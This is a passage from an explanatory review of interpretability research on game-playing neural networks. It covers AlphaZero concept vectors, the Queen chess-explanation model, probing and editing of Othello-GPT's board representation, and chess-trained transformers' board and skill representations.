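The study had no control group of players who solved the second set without seeing AlphaZero's answers to the first, or after studying answers to unrelated puzzles. After a dozen solutions, a player may realise that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles, and could do better on the next dozen just by distrusting first impressions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming may explain part of the gain, but expect it to matter less for players of this level, who routinely look for hidden ideas. That is plausible, but the same players missed three quarters of the first set, which left plenty of room for a general hint to help. The second set may also have been easier. Puzzles were assigned at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with only four per concept, the sets could still differ in difficulty by chance.

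*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. Players may know an idea and still reject the move because they miss something later in the line. The bishop puzzle supports this. Provoking a pawn weakness is a standard idea, and the hard part is seeing that this particular weakness makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. A grandmaster who overlooks that may know the concept but lack the calculating power to see the sacrifice.

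A crossover experiment would separate these explanations better. Half the players would study concept A and the other half concept B, and then everyone would solve new puzzles for both. Equal gains on both concepts would point to practice or priming. A larger gain on the studied concept would show that the vector groups positions by something a person can learn.

Even a clear success would not show whether AlphaZero uses the vector when it chooses a move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* includes an intervention that amplifies a concept in the network's activations, but only for concepts that people had labelled. For the new concepts, the vector correlates with AlphaZero's choices, but the optimisation selected it for that correlation.

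### Queen: a language model that reads an engine's activations

The grandmasters had to work from examples because the method produces vectors without descriptions. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, instead train a language model to put an engine network's activations into words. Their model, Queen, recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains the move in prose.

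Queen joins two existing networks. A Leela Chess Zero network with 240 million weights processes the position, and SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with about 3 billion weights, writes the text. Sixteen added layers feed weighted mixtures of Leela's activations for the 64 squares into the language model.

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these connections and some new chess tokens, using questions whose answers a program could check. Queen learned to list the pieces on a given file with 99.97% accuracy, and to find legal moves, captures and checks after a given series of moves with 96% accuracy. These results show that Leela's activations contain the board position. But the connections and the language model together are a very powerful probe, with 470 million weights in the connections alone, so much of the reasoning about future positions may happen outside Leela.

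Queen then learned to write explanations, starting from 8,602 analyses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and continuing with seven rounds of training on its own output. In each round, it analysed the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merged the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish screened the moves, and Queen trained on the explanations that remained.

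Over the seven rounds, Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The Leela network alone rates 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). The 514 in that title is the rating of a version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained before the seven rounds, which received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations. It lost all 32 of its test games, while the version with Leela reached 1782. Losing every game gives a rating of 514, the lowest the test can give. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so a player rated 1200 would probably have lost every game as well. The engine network clearly made a large difference at that stage, but there is no such measurement for the finished model.

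### Are Queen's reasons Leela's reasons?

The reasons Queen gives for a strong move could be unrelated to how either Queen or Leela arrived at it. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that Queen reconstructs Leela's move and then attaches a justification. They took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves and found that Queen's move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them, so Queen does not simply copy Leela. But when Leela picks a different move, Queen's reasons for its own move can hardly explain Leela's choice.

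Queen might also be justifying its choices after the fact. In the paper's sample explanation, the best move appears before any of the lines that support it. A language model writes from left to right, so those written lines cannot have influenced the choice, although similar computation may have happened in the activations beforehand.

Training did not reward agreement between the stated reasons and Leela's computation. Stockfish checked the moves, and the style of reasoning came from other text. The paper describes a second version of Queen that was first trained on template sentences based on Stockfish's old evaluation function. In the sample position, both versions recommend the same queen move. One version's explanation is that the move prepares to connect the rooks, while the other's is that it keeps a bishop flexible and avoids committing a rook too early. Both explanations may be sound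 chess, but both versions read the same Leela network, so the difference must come from how the rest of the model was trained.

Some of the reasons are wrong even about the board. The sample explanation describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and its own explanations 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues think that motifs invented in one round may carry over into the next round's training text. Even a perfect score would not have settled the question about Leela, because the judge compared the explanations with the position and Stockfish's analysis, without access to Leela's activations.

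Activation patching could test whether Queen's explanations describe Leela's computation, but the paper reports no such test. Suppose Queen's explanation for a move is that it stops a mate threat, and a researcher patches the threat out of Leela's activations. If the explanation describes Leela's computation, the threat should disappear from the explanation and Leela's preference for the move should weaken. If only the explanation changes, Queen decoded the threat correctly from Leela's activations, but Leela's choice did not depend on it.

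## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied Othello-GPT, a small language model whose only input is a list of moves from the board game Othello. If its activations contain the board position, the network must have computed it from the moves. AlphaZero's network receives the position as input, so finding the board in its activations would show very little.

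### What the network receives

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. White may turn them back a few moves later.

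Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. The tokens don't encode colour or geometry, so the network has to learn from the games that C4 lies directly below B4 and that odd and even moves belong to different players. AlphaZero, by contrast, has the board's structure and the rules built in, and it learns to win rather than to predict the next move in a recorded game.

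Such a list makes it easy to recover which squares are occupied. A square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared, and a weighted sum over the input can check that. A disc's colour is much harder to recover because it depends on every flip since a player placed the disc, and each flip depends on the colours of other discs at the time.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. Strategy plays no part in such games, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained on a much smaller collection of games between expert players, had an error rate of 5.17%.

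To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that begins with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, which cut a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had not seen. This rules out memorising whole games, but not memorising smaller patterns, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position and the same short lines of discs occur in every part of the tree.

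### Decoding the board

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations for each move in the list. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and a block of neurons then processes the result. Each neuron computes one activation from a weighted sum.

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than their lowest error of 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error of just 1.7% after the seventh layer. Their error on the untrained network was never below 25.4%, so the probe's own computing power can't explain its success.

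A stricter baseline for this task than an untrained network is to predict the board from a record of which player placed each disc, ignoring all the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that this method gets 80% of squares right. In the same comparison, the linear probe for black, white and empty got 74% right, so its score gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

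Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way". The claim that it represents the board has held up much better than the claim that the representation is nonlinear.

### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations until its output fitted a board of their choice. If **x** stands for the activations and *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the chosen board, each step is

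$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

The derivative gives the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The chosen board differed from the real one in only one square, such as a black disc on E6 instead of a white one.

One edit was not enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour. Li and colleagues prevented this by repeating the edit after every layer from the fourth onward.

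They tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's *N* most probable moves, counting both wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves as errors. For example, if the legal moves are *a*, *b* and *c* and the network's top three are *a*, *b* and *d*, there are two errors.

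| Boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since errors come in pairs, 0.12 amounts to about 60 wrong squares in 1,000 cases. The unreachable boards are the harder test because they can't have appeared in training, so the network could not have learned which moves go with each position as a whole. Its predictions still followed the rules as applied to the edited board.

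Editing only the last layers changed the board that the probe decoded but had much less effect on the moves. Li and colleagues conclude that the network then has too few layers left to work out the new legal moves, as one would expect if later layers calculate the moves from the board. An edit found by optimisation might also change the probability of particular moves directly, without going through the board, but if this were the whole explanation, editing only the last layers should work at least as well.

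The same technique can show which squares matter for a move. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a line, only the nearest one mattered. This matches the rules, because the nearest disc is still trapped if one further along changes colour, but the move traps nothing in that line if the nearest disc changes colour. For the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as they would if the choice depended on strategy.

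### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the side to move and "yours" if it belongs to the other side, instead of labelling it black or white. The following table applies both sets of labels to a square that holds a black disc when White is about to move.

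| White's move | Label before the move (White to move) | Label after the move (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the disc alone | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| flips the disc | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |

A disc's relative label changes every turn unless the disc has just been flipped. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe on the same network never exceeded 75%. On Garg's stricter test, the linear probe for relative labels scored 99%, against 81% for a baseline that ignores flips.

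We can now explain why the earlier linear probes failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the side to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can detect whether they are equal, just as no weighted sum could detect a mate threat that depended on two activations being different. A nonlinear probe can, so it recovered black and white by combining two facts that were each available in linear form.

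Edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square and added a multiple of it to the activations at every layer:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{p}$$

This single addition replaced the repeated gradient steps and worked at least as well. When they flipped a disc, they averaged 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, and got 0.02 errors, against 2.73 without an edit. Simple edits are stronger evidence than optimised ones because they leave less room for accidental side effects. The direction comes from the probe, and the researcher chooses only how far to move along it.

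The attention heads provide further evidence that does not depend on probes. Some draw only on moves by the side to move, and others only on the opponent's moves. This split is a natural way to compute whether a piece is "mine" or "yours", but not whether it is black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found the linear board representation, even in a one-layer Othello-GPT.

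The relative labels also suit the task, because a move is legal if a line of "yours" ends in "mine", whichever colour is to move. One set of weights can therefore check legality for both players, while a network that used black and white labels would need two sets or an extra step.

Nanda and colleagues treat the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Li and colleagues had asked about the board in a spectator's terms, and so drew the wrong conclusion about the form of the representation, though not about its existence. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so the network tracks the discs under either one. But the relative description is the better account of the mechanism, because it matches the directions that later layers use. Its terms are still a human choice, since Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides rather than playing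 for one, and "mine" can only mean "the same colour as the next disc".

Even whether a representation is linear can depend on how we describe what it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

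### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board after each move as a person following a game would. Suppose the network finishes computing the board after move 20 at the fifth layer. When it processes move 21, only later layers can use that result, so the next board would be finished at the sixth layer at the earliest. Updating this way through a whole game would take about 60 layers. The network therefore has to work out most of the flips in parallel, using incomplete information about earlier positions.

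Nanda and colleagues identified some of the steps. The first layer's attention heads collect the squares that players have already used, which is nearly enough to determine which squares are empty. A probe for empty squares was 98.9% accurate before the first block of neurons. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc from the activations made the predicted moves fit a board on which that disc had not changed colour, though less reliably than editing the board representation directly. Subtracting this direction gave an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without an edit.

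In 2024, an analysis posted on an online forum proposed that the network computes the rest of the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of that analysis's examples, a neuron in the second layer. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", meaning that the discs belong to the opponent of the side to move. The idea is that a player who has just played at the edge has probably trapped the discs next to it, so the discs in that line now belong to that player.

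This is a good guess, but it can be wrong. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 to the other side, the move traps nothing along this line, and C4 should be "mine". Other rules then have to outweigh this one. The 2024 analysis found signs of this. The decoded state of many squares shifted back and forth through the early layers before it settled. The analysis also found that the rule for A4 did not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

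That last finding may be due more to the architecture than to how well the network has learned the game. AlphaZero's convolutions use the same weights at every square, so a pattern learned in one place works everywhere. Othello-GPT doesn't share weights between squares in this way, so even a simple rule for flipping discs would need a separate copy for each line of the board.

### How the network computes the legal moves

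The sixth and seventh layers mostly compute moves from the board. Singh and colleagues described the neurons in these layers with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether C2 is empty or D3 is "yours". For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, a tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Many of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal or row makes a particular move legal.

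The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons instead. The trees therefore reproduce most of what these neurons contribute.

Singh and colleagues also tested the individual descriptions. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one diagonal and one row. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern and measured the effect on positions where only that pattern, or only the other, made the move legal. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the matching pattern and in 8% of those with the other. These figures exclude the squares next to the centre, where the results were weaker.

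The difference shows that the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the matching positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer had no accurate tree. Some may follow rules too long for a tree with four questions, and others may be interpretable only as part of a group.

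Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that the linear probe used after the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on what remained. It scored 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. There was therefore no second linear copy, though a nonlinear one could have survived.

Late in the game, the network does not always derive legal moves from its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see when the right moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. It held even when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. At that stage few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network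 may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has enough neighbours of the right kind. Still, the network evidently uses the board as well as the shortcut, because editing the board in these late positions changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as before, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

### Do many local rules amount to a world model?

Some writers treat a bag of heuristics and a world model as alternatives, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 analysis in this way in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which also reports a new experiment. They reasoned that a network that has learned the board should use it when learning something new. They randomly labelled each Othello position 0 or 1 and gave trained networks a few examples to learn from. If a network generalises by position,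 it should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for lists that lead to different boards.

On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the 0.71 and 0.84 scored by a transformer with no Othello training. The trained networks tended to group together boards that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board, and found that the output often contained errors but still implied the correct legal moves. They infer that such a network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

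This is a real limit on what Othello-GPT learns from its training, but it doesn't contradict the probes and edits. A network can represent the board in its activations and still learn a new task from something else, such as the set of legal moves, which its final layers prepare. Getting the whole board right is also a demanding standard. A probe that is right about each square 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 64 squares right only 73% of the time. Vafa and colleagues may also have used weaker networks, since they reported that about 90% of top predictions were legal, compared with the 99.99% that Li and colleagues reported.

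The disagreement depends partly on what "world model" means. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, and distinguish this from an explicit model of how one state leads to the next. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes in the model the pathways by which the activations influence the predictions, and treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of both the board and the rules.

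There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the current state of the board. Its local rules together compute the board by adding their contributions in a shared set of directions, three for each square. Later neurons use those directions to find legal moves. The network represents and uses the board whether it computes it with many local rules or a single formula.

The evidence that the network represents the rules of the game is much weaker. Nobody has found a part of it that corresponds to the general rule about trapping discs. The 2024 analysis could not rule one out, but considered it more likely that the network has only the many special cases. A network with a general rule should handle unusual arrangements as well as common ones, while a network with special cases should fail where its rules give conflicting answers or none. The 0.01% of its predicted moves that are illegal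 would be a good place to look for such failures.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally that shallow heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist within one model, and that the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task. In Othello-GPT, the mechanism can change within a single game, since the network relies more on shortcuts as the board fills up.

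### Other model families

Most of these results come from one network design, and several of the studies analysed the same weights. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, all seven had error rates below 0.1%. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse when they had few games to learn from.

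Legal-move prediction is therefore easy to replicate, but Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about internal boards is less convincing. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's final activations to another's and measured how similar the two became, but did not probe for individual squares or edit activations. The similarities range from 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger support for an internal board than the earlier probes.

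But two models could have similar activations because both represent the latest move or the stage of the game. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, 27% to 38% of these models' top predictions were illegal moves, so the models can't have shared a reliable representation of the board. Probing each fully trained model for "mine" and "yours" would be a more direct test.

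### One network, several rule sets

Chawla and colleagues used the same probes and edits on networks like Othello-GPT, but trained them on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each and no labels showing which game a sequence came from. The NoMidFlip variant has the same rules as Othello, except that only the two outermost trapped discs in a line change colour, so if a move traps three discs, the middle one stays as it was. In DelFlank, trapped discs are removed from the board, and a move is legal next to any disc of the mover's own colour. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

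The network used largely the same board representation for each game. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a NoMidFlip or DelFlank game nearly as well as directions from a probe trained on that game.

Iago shows that the representation depends little on the names of the moves. The probe directions for Othello and Iago initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. Applying a single rotation to each layer's directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. When Chawla and colleagues then gave the network ordinary Othello moves and rotated its activations at any one of the first seven layers, it predicted the right continuation in Iago's scrambled names. The two sets of names have nothing in common, so the network must have learned the relations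 between squares from the structure of the game.

Sharing a board between Othello and NoMidFlip is difficult because many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different positions, and the moves alone don't determine which game is being played. The best prediction is an average of the predictions for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. If both games are equally likely, and a move is one of ten legal moves in Othello but illegal in NoMidFlip, the network should give it a probability of 0.5 × 1/10, or 5%.

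Chawla and colleagues found that the neurons of the fourth layer mark the squares on which the two games would have different discs, and that an attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. To test this mechanism, they gave the network ambiguous lists of moves. Moves legal only in Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. The researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by changing the activations of those neurons and that attention head. Doing the same to another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

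DelFlank gave a different result. Its games soon contain moves that would be illegal in Othello, so very few lists of moves remain legal in both games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both at move 10. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer lists that were legal in both, it in effect represented them as Othello games. At the fifth layer, a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate, while a probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Pushing the activations toward DelFlank at the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77% and shifted the predicted moves toward DelFlank's rules. The same push at the fifth layer, where it had worked for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect on the moves.

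These experiments used one size of network, trained once for each mixture and always with equal numbers of games. Even so, they add a condition to the functional description of Othello-GPT: if a network has learned two games, the description must specify which game's rules apply. For the same list of moves, "this direction marks an opposing disc on D4" can be true under one set of rules and false under the other. A probe trained on labels from only one game would not reveal the conflict.

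## Language models trained on chess game records

Othello-GPT learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely. Human games are more predictable because players repeat openings, recapture pieces and castle early, so a model might predict many of their moves without tracking the board accurately. Karvonen notes that the edits that worked on Othello-GPT had worked poorly on a network trained on 132,921 human Othello games. Either human games don't lead a network to represent the board, or there were too few of them. Researchers can test this with chess because billions of human games are available online.

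### Inferring the board from predicted moves

The earliest evidence came from the moves a model predicts. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and three colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as a starting square and a destination. They stopped a game before a move, gave the model only the starting square of that move, and checked which destination it predicted. In their example, White has a bishop on f1. Predicting g1 would suggest that the model had failed to track the kind of piece, because a bishop can't move sideways, while predicting g2 would suggest that it had failed to track the white pawn on that square.

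A model trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal destination square 97.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for one trained on 15,000 games. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game (counting each player's turn as a move), and none of the move sequences leading to them appeared in the training data. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version on records that sometimes included the letter of the moving piece. Given the letter for a knight, for example, this model had to predict the square of a knight that could move. It was always right when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the actual game, and right 99.6% of the time for other kinds.

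However, predicting a legal move doesn't require tracking the whole board. To find a move for the bishop on f1, a model mostly needs to track the squares on two diagonals. These tests also don't show how the model represents the squares internally.

### Decoding and editing the chessboard

Karvonen examined the internals of two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, trained on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next character of records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This notation gives the knight's destination, f3, but not its starting square. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, about 1300 Elo. It wasn't replaying memorised games, since all 100 games in a random sample differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

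The probes assigned one of 13 labels to each square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece from either side. As in the work on Othello-GPT, Karvonen labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", and trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns. The best linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. Much of the untrained copies' score comes from empty squares. The probes' F1 scores, which penalise both missed pieces and false detections, were at least 0.97 for every kind of piece in the trained models and at most 0.68 in the untrained ones.

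To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 such cases and checked whether they were legal with that piece removed.

| 16-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
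|---|---|---|
| without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| with the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit changed which moves the model made with other pieces, as it should if later layers calculate moves from the board. The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% does not show this on its own, because most other moves would still be legal on the new board if the edit only discouraged the model from moving that pawn. However, the edited model's moves were legal more often on the new board than on the original one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only with the pawn gone, such as a queen moving to the square it had occupied. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of moves could be of this kind.

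The edits were less precise than those in Othello-GPT. After Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probes also became less certain about the other pawns. The effect depended heavily on the layer, as these results for editing a single layer of the 8-layer model show:

| Layer edited | Legal with the piece removed | Change from no edit (41.0%), in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
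| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing the last layer achieved almost nothing, even though the board can still be decoded late in the network.

### Inferring the players' skill

The moves of a chess game determine the position on the board, but they are only evidence of the players' ratings, which the model's input never includes. Finding those ratings in the activations would show that a network can go beyond tracking the board and estimate a hidden cause of its data.

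Such an estimate would help with prediction. Suppose that weak players make a certain kind of blunder 10% of the time, strong players make it 1% of the time, and weak and strong players are equally common. Before seeing any moves, the best forecast of the chance of such a blunder is 5.5%. After two such blunders, the odds that the player is weak are 100 to 1, and the forecast should rise to 9.9%.

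Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but the error was only 215 for an untrained model, because most players in the data had similar ratings. The difference was clearer when the probe had to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the 16-layer model and 69.3% for its untrained copy. Accuracy was highest at the last layer, whereas the board was easiest to decode at earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and candidate moves in parallel with the players' skill, then uses the skill estimate to choose among those moves.

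A probe could reach 90% by detecting something that merely goes with skill, such as the choice of opening. Karvonen therefore tested whether changing the estimate changes the play. The average activations over 2,000 games by low-rated players, subtracted from the average over 2,000 games by high-rated players, gave a skill vector. Karvonen added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting. Draws count as half a win in these scores for the 16-layer model:

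| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The improvement in play is better evidence than the decline, because almost any damage makes a model play worse. Karvonen guarded against this by using only edits that left more than 98% of moves legal, but a model can play badly without breaking the rules. After 20 random moves, the skill probe classified 99.4% of games as the work of low-rated players. A model trained to continue such games should then predict weak moves, even if it could predict better ones. Adding the skill vector recovered much of the strength lost after the random moves, without any further training.

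The vector more likely represents skill than how normal a game looks, because Karvonen computed it from ordinary games that differed in the players' ratings, although the second interpretation would also explain why it helped most after random moves. A vector taken from the skill probe itself worked nearly as well in games that began with random moves, raising the score to 42.2%. This result links the decodable information to the model's play more directly than the probe's accuracy does.

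Game records also don't state a player's style. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Karvonen's larger model on the games of each of ten grandmasters. Each copy can imitate its player without inferring who is playing, so this differs from estimating a player's skill during a game.

### Searching for games that lead to illegal moves

A model can make legal moves 99.8% of the time and still fail in positions that ordinary games rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such positions. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

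In their method, an adversary plays White against the model. The adversary may play only legal moves. Before each one, it considers every legal move *a* and looks up the probability *P* that the model would give to each illegal reply *b*. If *s* is the game so far, it plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal}} P(b \mid s, a)$$

For instance, if the most probable illegal reply has a 2% probability after one White move and a 30% probability after another, the adversary prefers the second move. The model then plays its most probable move. The adversary wins if that move is illegal or if the model wrongly predicts that the game is over.

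Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 12-layer transformers using six collections of games, three of random games and three of games played by people or engines. They started each attack from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the model's training data. The table below shows how often different strategies for White succeeded against two models trained to predict the next token.

| White's strategy | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
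|---|---|---|
| provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% |
| play random legal moves | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| play the model's own favourite legal moves | 17.2% | 28.7% |

Both models made legal moves about 99.9% of the time on test games like those they were trained on. That average is weak evidence of soundness, because an adversary has many chances to find one failure.

The model trained on human games seems much more robust than the one trained on random games, but part of the gap comes from false endings. Against the random-game model, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. Most of the human-game model's failures when White played the moves that model ranked highest were also false endings. About 70% of the human games it was trained on stopped early, usually because a player resigned, so the model may sometimes have been predicting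 a resignation rather than misapplying the rules.

The human-game model also benefited from familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 20 random moves instead of an opening from the training data, the strongest adversary succeeded in 66.7% of games, rising to 86.4% with 60 random moves. A model trained on competitive games gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which tends to keep play in positions it can handle unless the game starts from a random opening.

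Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves, which teaches the rules more directly. With 10 million random games, these models survived the strongest attack for 81 moves on average instead of 51, but nearly all eventually failed. Many failed soon after move 150, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models lack an abstract board representation that works for games of any length. A simpler possible explanation is that this type of transformer learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for later places had received no training. Some models that encoded place in the sequence differently did make legal moves past that point, although as a group they were even easier to attack.

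### Does the decoded board affect the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity also used linear board probes, with results that seem to contradict Karvonen's. They trained some models to predict moves and make the board decodable at the same time. In the models trained on the largest collections, the probe then decoded almost every square correctly, but resistance to attack changed little when games began with familiar openings. After 60 random moves, the joint training helped the human-game model more, reducing the strongest adversary's success from 86.4% to 79.7% and that of random play from 49.5% to 34.3%.

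In the next test, the adversary chose moves that made the probe as wrong as possible. If the model relied on the board decoded by the probe, this should have caused illegal moves. The attack increased the probe's errors but was less effective than random play at causing illegal moves, succeeding in 54.1% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves it caused would have been legal on the decoded board.

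Finally, they compared two gradients at the last layer: the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the board probe, and the direction that would most affect the move prediction. The two were almost perpendicular. This fits their view that the two tasks use separate parts of the activations, but any two unrelated directions in a space of 768 activations are nearly perpendicular. The probe's gradient also reflects only the squares it still predicts incorrectly or with low confidence, so the comparison gives little evidence about the squares it predicts correctly and confidently.

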